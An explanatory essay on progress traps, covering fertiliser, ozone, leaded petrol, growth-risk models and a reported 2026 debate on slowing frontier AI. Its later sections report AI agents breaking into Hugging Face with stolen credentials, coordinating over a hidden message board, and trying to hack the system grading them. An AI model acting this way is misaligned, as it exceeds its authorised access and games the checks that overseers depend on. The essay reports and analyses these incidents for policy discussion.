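Taxes and shared ownership could offset some of a technology's harm, but many optimists expect more from further invention. *Scholars explain the ideology that says technology is the answer to every problem* (Avle and Hardy, 2024) describes the boldest version of this view, the investor Marc Andreessen's claim in a 2023 manifesto that more technology can solve any material problem, including those that technology created.

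In *The Ultimate Resource* (second edition, 1996), the economist Julian Simon explained how invention could solve shortages of natural resources. When more people with higher incomes want a resource, its price rises, which prompts inventors and entrepreneurs to look for new supplies or substitutes. Many fail at their own expense, but in a free society some eventually succeed, and the price ends up lower than before the shortage. Substitutes can work because people need what a material does for them more than the material itself. Glass fibre, for example, can carry phone calls that once needed copper. Simon concluded that shortages leave people better off in the long run, because people keep the knowledge they gained in solving them.

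In 1980 Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that five metals would cost less, after inflation, ten years later. All five did, and Ehrlich paid him $576. But researchers later found that Ehrlich would have won in most ten-year periods since 1900, so Simon was lucky with the decade. Metal prices vary too much to test a theory about the long run with a single decade of data.

Simon also argued that people must create more than they use up, because otherwise the species would have died out long ago. This argument has a selection bias, since only a species that has survived can look back on its record. Wright made the opposite mistake by studying mainly societies that fell.

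A more serious limit is that Simon's mechanism depends on prices. A factory that can dump waste in a river for free has little reason to look for a cleaner process. Simon wanted everyone to pay the full cost their activities impose on others, but polluters often don't. His theory therefore works better for shortages that buyers notice than for harm that falls on someone else.

The physicist David Deutsch makes a more general case in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He argues that people can achieve anything the laws of nature allow if they have the right knowledge, and that although they will always face new problems, every problem is soluble. This is also a reason not to stop inventing, because a society that stopped would still face droughts, epidemics and the side effects of its existing machines.

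According to a Times Higher Education review of *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch counts Easter Island among the "closed" societies that suppress change. That fits poorly with the stone-covered gardens the islanders developed. Calling a problem "soluble" is also a weaker claim than it sounds, since a solution can be possible under the laws of physics and still come too late.

Jason Crawford, who founded the Roots of Progress Institute, accepts more of the pessimists' case. In *Progress happens because solutions create new problems to solve*, he writes that the benefits of progress come with "inextricable costs and risks", among them pollution, carcinogens and rogue AI. He wants people to fully accept these problems and work to solve them.

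### Synthetic fertiliser

In 1898 the chemist William Crookes warned the British Association for the Advancement of Science that the world could run short of wheat by the early 1930s. Good new farmland was running out, and higher yields required more nitrogen, which plants need to make protein. The main source of nitrogen fertiliser was nitrate from the Chilean desert, and Crookes thought it might last only a few more decades. He called on chemists to find a way to use the nitrogen in the air.

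Air is almost four-fifths nitrogen, but its atoms are bound so tightly in pairs that most plants can't use them. In 1909 Fritz Haber showed that nitrogen and hydrogen would combine into ammonia under high pressure:

N₂ + 3H₂ → 2NH₃

The reaction turns four gas molecules into two, so high pressure favours ammonia. Cooling the gases favours it too, because the reaction gives off heat, but cold gases react far too slowly. The practical solution was to run the reaction at roughly 400 to 500 °C with a catalyst, a substance that speeds up the reaction without being used up. Carl Bosch and his colleagues at the company BASF made this work on an industrial scale, and their first factory opened in 1913.

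The shortage Crookes had predicted for the 1930s never came. In 1931 the world had too much wheat, mostly because farmers in North America, Argentina and elsewhere had ploughed more land than he expected. Chile still mines nitrate today. The Haber–Bosch process became far more important after 1950, as the population grew. Vaclav Smil estimated that about 40 per cent of the world's people depended on it around 2000, and Jan Willem Erisman and colleagues put the share at 48 per cent in 2008. If the share is still in that range, more than three billion people depend on synthetic nitrogen for their food. (These estimates take present diets as given. People could get by with less fertiliser if they ate less meat, because much of the world's grain goes to animals.)

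In the benefit formula, the process restored a supporting condition, soil nitrogen, that farming had been using up. This is the best kind of evidence for Simon and Deutsch, because chemists went from Crookes's warning to a working factory in only 15 years, and their solution let farmers grow more food than they could have if the old supply had lasted.

Synthetic ammonia also helped Germany to keep fighting in the First World War. It replaced Chilean nitrate, which Germany needed for explosives as well as fertiliser and could no longer import because of the British blockade.

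Nitrogen fertilizer later caused pollution. Crops take up only about half of the nitrogen that farmers add to their fields, and much of the rest washes into rivers and the sea, where it feeds algae. When the algae die and decay, the water loses its oxygen, and fish suffocate or leave. In 2008 Robert Diaz and Rutger Rosenberg counted more than 400 such "dead zones" along the world's coasts. Soil bacteria also turn some of the nitrogen into nitrous oxide, which warms the climate about 270 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide over a century. Making the ammonia also emits roughly 450 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, because most of the hydrogen in it comes from natural gas.

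Giving up synthetic fertiliser quickly would be disastrous. Sri Lanka banned its import in 2021, rice harvests fell sharply, and the government reversed the ban before the end of the year. A slower transition with more manure and nitrogen-fixing crops would have done less damage, but it could hardly replace the synthetic nitrogen that feeds billions of people.

The Consilience Project, which publishes essays on threats to civilisation, uses artificial fertiliser as its main example in an essay against the usual idea of progress. It acknowledges that fertiliser greatly increased the food supply, but emphasises the far-reaching damage to human health and the environment. It calls progress "immature" when people measure the intended benefit and ignore the side effects. It counts a change as progress only if people look for side effects systematically and deal with them in advance as far as reasonably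 possible.

That standard would have been hard to meet in 1913. The chemist Paul Crutzen did not explain until 1970 how nitrous oxide leads to the loss of ozone, which protects life from ultraviolet light. A government that wanted a full account of the side effects first would have waited more than half a century while the population outgrew its food supply. The standard is more useful once people know about the damage. Most farmers still don't pay for the dead zones their fertiliser helps to cause, so the price signal in Simon's theory is missing. The Consilience Project wants those costs included from the start. It also accepts that any lasting future will probably need advanced technology, which puts it closer to Simon than its criticism of progress suggests.

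People have also reduced the harm without giving up the benefit. In a campaign between 2005 and 2015, Zhenling Cui and colleagues advised about 21 million small farmers in China on how much fertiliser to use and when. Average yields rose by about 11 per cent while nitrogen use fell by 15 to 18 per cent. The campaign took more than 1,000 researchers and a large network of local advisers, so rising prices alone did not produce the improvement.

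Synthetic fertiliser therefore fits the loose sense of a progress trap better than the strict one. It does acidify some soils, but a dead zone at sea doesn't make fertiliser work less well on land. The lock-in is about as strong as it could be, but farmers can avoid part of the harm by using fertiliser more carefully.

### Risk per year and risk per step

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) uses an economic model to make the claim that stopping is dangerous more precise. It covers the risk of human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. It distinguishes state risk, which people face every year a dangerous technology exists, from transition risk, which comes with developing something new. A nuclear arsenal poses a state risk because a war could start in any year. An experiment with a new virus poses a transition risk, which ends if the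 experiment goes well.

Suppose that at today's rate of progress society needs 100 years to get past a dangerous period, with a 0.2 per cent chance of catastrophe each year. Its chance of survival is 0.998 to the power of 100, or 82 per cent. If progress is twice as fast, the period lasts only 50 years and the chance of survival rises to 90 per cent. Suppose instead that the danger comes from 20 inventions, each with a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe. The chance of survival is 0.99 to the power of 20, also 82 per cent, and making the inventions sooner doesn't change it.

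Haste can also make each step more dangerous, for example by leaving less time for tests. In the last column of the table, the risk of each invention doubles when the speed doubles.

**Chance of surviving the dangerous period (invented numbers)**

| Speed of progress | Risk per year | Risk per step | Risk per step that grows with speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of today's | 67% | 82% | 90% |
| Today's | 82% | 82% | 82% |
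| Double today's | 90% | 82% | 67% |

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model covers all three cases with one number, ζ (zeta). Doubling the speed halves the time but multiplies the danger in each year by 2^ζ, so it multiplies total risk by 2^(ζ − 1). In the three columns, ζ is 0, 1 and 2.

Stopping invention completely has very different effects in the first two cases. If society stays at a level of technology with a 0.1 per cent yearly risk, its chance of survival is 37 per cent after 1,000 years and less than 1 per cent after 5,000. But if all the danger comes from new inventions, stopping is the safest choice.

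Most societies probably face both kinds of risk. Suppose that there are 20 dangerous years at the first rate and 16 dangerous inventions of the kind that haste makes worse. If v is the speed of progress and today's speed is 1, the risks add up to about

0.04/v + 0.16v.

The chance of survival is highest, at 85 per cent, at half of today's speed. It is 82 per cent at today's speed and 71 per cent at double that, but only 66 per cent at a tenth of today's speed. In a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest rate of growth is typically above zero and may easily be high. The safest rate depends on the mix of risks, which nobody has measured well.

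### What safety spending adds

For the cases in the first column, faster progress helps only if the dangerous period eventually ends. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that greater wealth could end it. As people get richer, they value an extra purchase less and have more to lose from a catastrophe, so they are willing to pay more for safety.

In one model, society consumes a share x of what its technology, A, could provide and gives up the rest for safety. The yearly risk is proportional to A^α × x^β. In the main illustration, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people still consume everything it provides, the risk doubles. If they instead keep consumption at its old level and use the added capacity for safety, x falls by half and the risk becomes 2 × ¼, or half of what it was.

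A poor society is better off consuming everything at first, so the risk rises. Once it is rich enough, it begins to spend on safety and the risk falls. The risk falls fast enough for long-run survival only if the value of extra consumption declines quickly. The estimates that Trammell and Aschenbrenner use meet this condition. In their illustration, the yearly risk is about 0.1 per cent today and keeps rising for roughly another 25 years. The chance of survival from now on is 65 per cent, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise it by about 0.7 percentage points.

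The safety measures are severe. By the same formulas, society devotes so much of its growing capacity to safety that consumption eventually grows by only 0.8 per cent a year, while technology grows by 2 per cent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that this gives little support to anyone who wants faster progress without regulation, and they mention Andreessen's manifesto as a possible example of that view.

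They also assume that society chooses its safety spending well. They cite Toby Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk around 2020, but think this greatly understates all relevant efforts. They also cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that governments do much less than would be best even by ordinary economic standards.

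Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give an example in which the argument fails completely. If safety measures improve only with time, however fast the dangerous technology advances, a large enough acceleration makes catastrophe certain. Fudenberg and Koh assume something similar about AI safety research in their model. Better AI does help that research somewhat, but unless the research speeds up about as much as AI itself, faster progress could increase the total risk.

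### What delay costs in lives

Delay also leads to deaths that better medicine could have prevented. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 62 million people die each year, so if superintelligence could cure ageing, each year of delay might lead to tens of millions more deaths.

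Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never doing so. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it. With it, they would keep the low death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live for about another 1,400 years. If x is the chance that AI kills everyone at once, launching it increases average life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below 97 per cent. The result depends heavily on the cure for ageing. If AI extended the remaining 40 years only to 60, the limit would fall to 33 per cent.

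People can also wait for safer AI. In most of Bostrom's cases, the best delay is at most a few years. Waiting helps little if safety research hardly advances, and a short wait is enough if it advances very quickly. He often finds it best to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause briefly before full use, because researchers learn most once they can study the actual system.

Bostrom's timing model makes short delays look worse than they are because it gives people the same chance of dying in every year before the launch. With an average of 40 years left, that chance is 1 in 40, or 2.5 per cent. But only about 0.75 per cent of the world's population, or 62 million people, die each year, because most people are still far from old age. If the risk from AI is 20 per cent and future years count as much as present ones, waiting a year is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by about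 2 percentage points at Bostrom's death rate, or about half a point at the actual rate.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström raises broader objections in *Full speed ahead!*. He points out that Bostrom counts only people alive today, although many of them care about future generations. He also doubts that most people would accept a substantial risk of everyone's death for a chance to live 1,000 years, and he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes that risk.

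Bostrom acknowledges that his paper leaves out future generations and does not by itself justify any policy. In 2003 he showed that if all possible future people count equally, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it makes extinction less likely. The lives lost to delay are a real reason against it, but they are decisive only for someone who gives future people little weight and is confident that AI will cure ageing.

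### When solutions become harder to find

Simon expected each solution to leave society better able to solve the next problem. In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), Joseph Tainter argued that societies also solve problems by adding officials, specialists and rules, which they must then pay for every year. They usually try the cheapest and most effective solutions first, so later ones cost more and achieve less. A society can spend so much on maintaining itself that it has little left for a crisis.

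Tainter's main example is Rome. Conquest at first paid for itself with plunder, but the empire later had to defend long borders without that income. Emperors reduced the silver in the coins until hardly any was left, and then raised taxes to support a larger army and administration. In Tainter's account, these measures kept the empire going for a time but weakened the farmers who paid for them. He also gives the Byzantine Empire as an example of escape. In the seventh century, after losing much of its territory, it simplified its administration and gave soldiers land to support themselves.

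Research now has falling returns too. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in 2020 that keeping up the usual rate of improvement in computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. But chips kept improving because companies kept hiring more researchers. Falling returns therefore make progress more expensive without necessarily ending it. AI could lower the cost if it can do much of the research.

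Invention of this kind is only part of what the Canadian political scientist Thomas Homer-Dixon calls ingenuity. In *The Ingenuity Gap* (2000), he argued that a society's need for practical ideas can grow faster than its ability to produce and use them. It needs technical ingenuity, such as a new crop, and social ingenuity, such as institutions that get the crop to farmers. Social ingenuity is often harder to supply, because shortages can set groups against one another and powerful groups can block reform.

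The history of fertiliser supports this distinction. Chemists solved the problem Crookes had warned about within 15 years, but more than a century later most countries still haven't found an effective way to control nitrogen pollution. However, Homer-Dixon's ingenuity gap is difficult to measure, and problems that look unsolvable can later be solved. His argument is most useful as a reason to ask which kind of ingenuity a problem requires.

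### A discovery that allows no second try

Deutsch emphasises learning from mistakes, which is possible only if people survive them. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no known way to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it.

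He asked what would have happened if people could have made a nuclear bomb by heating sand in a microwave oven. Governments could not have kept sand away from everyone, and among billions of people a few would have wanted to destroy a city. Nuclear bombs in fact require rare materials and large factories, but physicists did not know that before they did the research.

Bostrom did not claim that the urn contains a black ball. If it does, better policing and stronger international government might protect people, but they could also make tyranny easier. The hypothesis therefore only weakly supports any particular restriction. It does show a gap in the argument from past success, because any society that can look back on its inventions has not yet drawn a black ball.

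In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Michael Nielsen (2024) looks for a way to take this danger seriously without giving up on science. Nielsen is a scientist who worked on AI and came to doubt whether he should have. He thinks that under present institutions someone will probably discover a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple method by which a few people could do catastrophic damage.

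Whether a recipe is ruinous depends partly on what else people have invented. A virus that would devastate one population may do little harm to one that is already immune, and an effective missile shield would have had very different consequences if it had come before long-range missiles. So the order of inventions matters as well as their speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that advancing vaccines while discouraging research that makes pathogens easier to engineer may do more good than changing the pace of all research.

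There may be no defence against some recipes, and the only protection would then be to avoid the research that leads to them. Nielsen draws on the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that "for progress there is no cure" and recommended patience, flexibility and intelligence. Nielsen accepts that people have handled the dangers of technology surprisingly well so far. He says he would leave the problem to later generations if superintelligence were not approaching, but he expects it to speed up dangerous discoveries as well as useful ones.

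Nielsen admits that he relies on intuition here. He suspects that physicists and chemists worry more than economists because they have a better sense of what matter can do. Arguing from a specific example is also hard, because anyone who knew a recipe for ruin should not publish it. His forecast therefore deserves less weight than a measured risk, but it is a good reason to develop defences before anyone needs them.

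### When AI can repair the harm it causes

AI is most likely to supply a good remedy when people can check the result easily and the damage is still reversible. Machine-checked proofs make software easy to check, and people can repair or replace most insecure systems. New antibiotics are harder because they still need long trials and paying customers. Testing a remedy for effects on children's learning may take most of a childhood.

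The checker also has to make different mistakes from the AI it checks. Suppose one model misses 10 per cent of the errors in its work, and a second model independently misses 10 per cent of those that remain. Only 1 per cent get through. But if the second model has similar training and misses half of the errors that the first one missed, 5 per cent get through, which is still an improvement on using one model but five times as many as when the second model's mistakes are independent.

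A more capable AI can make up for a doctor's lost skill by finding more cancers itself, which may be a good trade for patients. But if workers have lost economic leverage because AI does their work, having it do even more would make the problem worse. That problem calls for social ingenuity in Homer-Dixon's sense, such as new rules about ownership and power. AI can help draft the rules, but the people who benefit from the present arrangement still have to accept them or be outvoted.

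People also need to remain able to change course when they discover a new danger. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers an economy run by AI with fixed goals. If people or AI systems fix those goals before anyone realises that economic growth is increasing the risk of extinction, the AI may underestimate the danger and have no reason to act on it, even though it might be more than capable of finding a remedy.

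## Slowing or redirecting a technology: what has worked

The engineer Thomas Midgley helped create two products that spread around the world, did serious harm and then almost disappeared. At General Motors in 1921, he found that a lead compound stopped petrol engines from "knocking", or burning their fuel unevenly. In 1928 he and his colleagues developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as gases for refrigerators. Governments agreed to control CFCs 13 years after the first scientific warning, but drivers kept buying leaded petrol for almost a century.

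### The ozone layer

Early refrigerators ran on gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison a household if they leaked. CFCs were neither flammable nor poisonous in normal use, and manufacturers later put them into spray cans and foam too. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs were stable enough to drift up into the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light would split off their chlorine. The chlorine would then destroy the ozone there:

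Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second reaction frees the chlorine again, so a single atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules.

The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978, but their use in cooling, foam and electronics kept growing. In 1985 three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels over their station had fallen by more than a third since the mid-1970s. No one had predicted so large a loss there. An American satellite had recorded the same low values, but its data-processing software had flagged them as probable errors.

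In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of CFCs by about the end of the century. They signed before scientists had confirmed what was causing the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Later amendments required rich countries to stop making CFCs by 1996 and poorer ones by 2010, and created a fund to help pay for the change. Members could not trade CFCs with countries outside the treaty, which gave those countries a reason to join, and eventually every member of the United Nations did.

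The ozone layer is recovering slowly because CFCs last so long. CFC-12, one of the most common, has an atmospheric lifetime of about 100 years, so around 45 per cent of what was in the air in 1987 will still be there in 2067. According to a 2022 United Nations assessment, the ozone layer is expected to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica. In a 2009 simulation, Paul Newman and colleagues found that without the treaty, about two-thirds of the world's ozone would have disappeared by 2065.

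The gases that replaced CFCs were less harmful, but some of them warm the climate thousands of times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide, so in 2016 governments extended the treaty to cover them. Some producers also cheated. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, and others traced much of the increase to eastern China. Instruments thousands of kilometres away had detected the increase, so nobody had to rely on the producers' own records. Emissions then fell again.

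### Leaded petrol

The makers of leaded petrol were warned early. In October 1924, a year after sales began, five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died of lead poisoning, and dozens more fell ill. The physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted in 1925 that lead from car exhausts would poison the public so gradually that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before the government noticed. A committee appointed by the US Surgeon General examined 252 men over a few months, found no good grounds for a ban and urged further research. For the next 40 years, the lead and car industries paid for most of that research.

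The first effective rules against leaded petrol were meant to reduce smog. To meet them, American carmakers fitted most new cars from the 1975 model year with catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases. Lead ruins the catalyst, so these cars needed unleaded petrol. Between 1976 and 1980 the amount of lead in American petrol fell by about half, and the average level in Americans' blood fell by 37 per cent. That made the harm to the public very hard to dispute. In 1985 the Environmental Protection Agency ordered a further cut of about 90 per cent in the lead in petrol.

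More than 100 countries still sold leaded petrol in 2002, when the United Nations began a campaign against it. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in July 2021. Many small aircraft still use leaded fuel.

### What made escape possible, and how AI compares

In both cases, regulators had measured a harm, though the Montreal negotiators didn't wait for proof of its cause. Some harms from AI, such as break-ins to computer networks, can also be measured. But it takes years to show that people have lost a skill, and the harm that most worries supporters of a slowdown, AI escaping human control, may be impossible to measure until it has happened.

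A substitute also helped, but leaded petrol shows that having one is not enough. Midgley knew in the 1920s that adding alcohol to petrol prevented knocking, but his company preferred lead, which it could patent and which worked in tiny amounts. Oil companies had little reason to change until new cars could no longer run on leaded fuel. For AI, an existing model may serve a hospital or a school well, so slowing development need not take away the benefits people already have. But a developer competing for customers has no substitute for a more capable model. The closest equivalent to such a substitute would be an equally capable model that people could reliably control, and researchers do not yet know how to build one with confidence.

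Governments had few producers to supervise, but those producers had a great deal to lose. Innospec, the last large maker of the lead additive, admitted in 2010 that it had bribed officials in Indonesia and Iraq to protect its sales. The most advanced AI also comes from very few companies. The blogger Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks two American developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate it so thoroughly that others will struggle to catch up. Governments could therefore supervise a new capability much more easily when it first appears than after it spreads to models that anyone can download, which are only months behind.

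Finally, the rules applied to competitors. American refineries could remove lead without losing business to one another, because all of them had to obey the same law. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, supported international limits before the treaty, probably in part because they would bind its foreign rivals and create a market for substitutes. AI is more like CFCs than lead in that a stolen or uncontrolled model could do damage anywhere, whereas a country that banned lead protected its own children whatever its neighbours did.

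We can't tell from two successes how much each of these conditions matters without failures to compare them with, just as we can't tell what causes collapse from Wright's ruined civilisations alone. Indonesia's pesticide policy also addressed a measured harm and had a substitute available, but pesticide use rose again after national support ended, so escaping a progress trap may require decades of continued support.

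### The pacing debate of 2026

In mid-July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, detected an intruder in its data-processing systems. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its own AI was responsible. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, the AI had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI had been testing its agents' hacking skills but had not asked them to attack Hugging Face. The blogger thezvi writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that models in training had access for months to what amounted to a shared message board, which OpenAI noticed only after the attack.

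Anthropic, Meta and Google had the same problem as OpenAI. By mid-September each had disclosed that its models had broken into other organisations' systems. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations.

In late July, more than 1,000 employees of the leading AI developers signed an open letter on "pacing", or deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance (text in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools pacing would need, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

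On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for a slower pace now. One reason was that since roughly the summer, AI had been improving much faster because it was helping to build its successors. The other was the Hugging Face attack, in which the agents had acted as a group, with some sacrificing themselves for the group's success, and had tried to hack the system that was grading them. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

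Amodei thought that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about controlling dangerous ones. Current models can deceive people and carry out attacks, so he expects an extra year or two of research on them to greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

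1. Each leading developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and its promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

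Rival executives quickly agreed. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI would admit evaluators too, and that Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, but only Altman's reply included a specific commitment.

The two governments that mattered most were hostile to the proposal. President Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins". According to Alberto, Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook", and the state-run Global Times described it as an attempt to preserve American dominance and hold back China's AI. Beijing had grounds for suspicion, since Amodei also wanted tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China. The two countries took one small step towards cooperation that month, when the White House moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting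 AI incidents.

On 29 September Trump presented a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. They promised internal controls, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent committee of the board. None of these promises limits how fast the companies advance. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". The accord has no legal force, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it sets no common auditor or test method.

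Promised access for evaluators has proved hard to provide. Four researchers from METR, the nonprofit that reviewed Anthropic's data, spent 11 weeks at the company, but Anthropic removed the most important evidence from their published report. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) says the company considered this evidence proprietary and feared it would help competitors speed up their own research. That commercial worry is reasonable, but removing the evidence leaves outsiders unable to judge METR's conclusions. METR's access also depends on the company's consent, whereas a bank cannot turn away its government examiners. thezvi thinks neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has delivered everything that "employee-like access" implies.

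### The November sequel

In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei announced a six-week delay that moved the start of training from November to January. Anthropic may extend the delay, while smaller-scale research continues. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and has fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It has also set up restricted computing clusters to make its most sensitive models harder to steal.

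As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable, though safety research can start sooner. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* contrasts this with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require of every leading developer. The wait is meant to stop AI from building its own successors faster than people can understand them. Amodei also wants compulsory risk assessments and testing, evaluators inside every leading company, and a government power to block models that are too dangerous.

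Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic alone decides what counts as safety research during the 14 days, and that Amodei does not say who will check. It also compares the essay with a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress and that leaked in October. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could ask a court to stop a model, and only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The essay's proposal is much stricter, but its waiting period has no bill or sponsor.

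Tech Trenches also objects that such rules would protect established companies. Anthropic, which raised $81 billion, can easily afford auditors and a three-month wait, but a smaller rival trying to reach the frontier might not be able to. Because the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, they would spare most small developers, but not those most likely to challenge the leaders. But catalytic converters also cost money, and American regulators did not let small carmakers ignore the smog rules indefinitely. A government could reduce the problem by paying for the evaluators itself.

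### How six weeks became three days

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, used its computer model of AI progress to estimate how much time these measures would gain. It modeled the six-week delay as Anthropic postponing pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of text, while continuing the rest of its research. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gives a median estimate that this would delay dangerous capabilities by only two to three days.

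To see why the effect can be so small, suppose the new model would make Anthropic's research 6 per cent faster than the old one does (an invented figure). If the company gets the model 42 days late, it loses 42 × 0.06, or about 2.5 days of research. Meanwhile, researchers can still find improvements and use them when training starts in January.

A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every new model.

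| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | 2 weeks |
| | Automation of nearly all office work | 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait for every new model, from January 2027 | Full automation of AI research | 2 months |
| | Automation of nearly all office work | 3.5–5 months |

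These are medians from a wide range of results, and Lifland thinks the first is slightly too low. They also come from a group that expects AI to speed up its own development dramatically. If it does not, dangerous capabilities will arrive later with or without a delay, and none of these figures will be reliable. The two to three days measure only the time gained, so the delay could be more useful than that figure suggests if Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its models much harder to steal.

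Limiting computing power might gain more time. Larsen and Dean (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that no more than 15 per cent of computing power go towards making models more capable, and that independent auditors verify how each company uses its chips. They roughly estimate that this would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself very rapidly, by a year. In their illustration, a company reduces capability research from 64 to 19 per cent of its computing and more than doubles the share that serves customers, so people would get more use out of existing AI but wait longer for better models.

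OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested a different limit, based partly on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. Companies would agree not to train models below a certain perplexity until they could monitor AI well enough. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) reply in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a company could game the score, for example by building a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Pachocki notes that the limit would also miss improvements made after pretraining. Computing power is harder to disguise, but auditors would still have to decide which work counts as capability research.

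### How long the United States could slow down alone

Amodei argues that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because otherwise Chinese developers would overtake them. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that the lead is six to seven months, but would be 13 to 14 months if China could not follow the United States so closely. Chinese companies train on the output of American models and copy methods that have already worked. If American companies held new models back for an extra six months, their rivals would lose about six months of models to learn from. Holding models back would help less if China could steal them.

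The United States also has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, according to *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026). If it gave up half, it would still have about four and a half times as much. Parrack also considers the objection that China might pool its chips while American companies divide theirs among competing projects.

In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian doubts that more favourable numbers would settle the matter. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Unlike the leader in the 2013 race model, a government that always wants a bigger lead will never use its lead to take precautions.

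The evidence suggests that the United States could slow AI development on its own by several months without too much risk, but not by several years. Whether that is enough depends on how hard it is to make AI safe. Amodei expects a year or two to help greatly, while Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years and will therefore probably require an agreement with China.

### Adapting to AI instead of slowing it

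Jamie Bernardi and colleagues argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that controlling which AI models exist becomes less practical as more developers can build them, so societies should also reduce the harm a given capability does once people have it. They can avoid harmful uses, defend against those that happen anyway, and remedy the remaining damage. For an attack on a hospital's computers, this could mean prosecuting people who sell hacking services, patching the hospital's software, and keeping backups of patients' records.

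Adaptation protects people from AI that is already widely available, and leaves them free to use it for other purposes. Its main weakness is that some harms have no remedy. It also places much of the burden on hospitals, schools and other organisations that did not create the danger. In the case of leaded petrol, relying on adaptation alone would have meant treating poisoned children while leaving the lead in the fuel.

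In an April 2025 essay, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, used the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between the first appearance of a dangerous AI capability and its wide spread. The first version usually needs an enormous amount of computing power, but cheaper versions follow. Governments can seldom prevent this spread for long, so Toner wants them to use the buffer to prepare.

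Anthropic's early release of Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations was an attempt to give defenders a head start in computer security. If open models are four to six months behind, the head start lasts about that long. Maintainers of open-source software needed longer, since most of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them were still unfixed almost seven months after the early release.

Companies could lengthen the buffer by releasing models to the public later, but ordinary users would then wait longer for the benefits, and whoever chose the first users could favour established firms. Restrictions may also push people towards models that nobody supervises. RAND's *Buying Time Against AI Proliferation* (2026) models how users choose between supervised and unsupervised AI when a policy changes their relative cost. Depending on the conditions, such a policy can steer users as intended, have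 little effect, or speed up the spread it was meant to slow.

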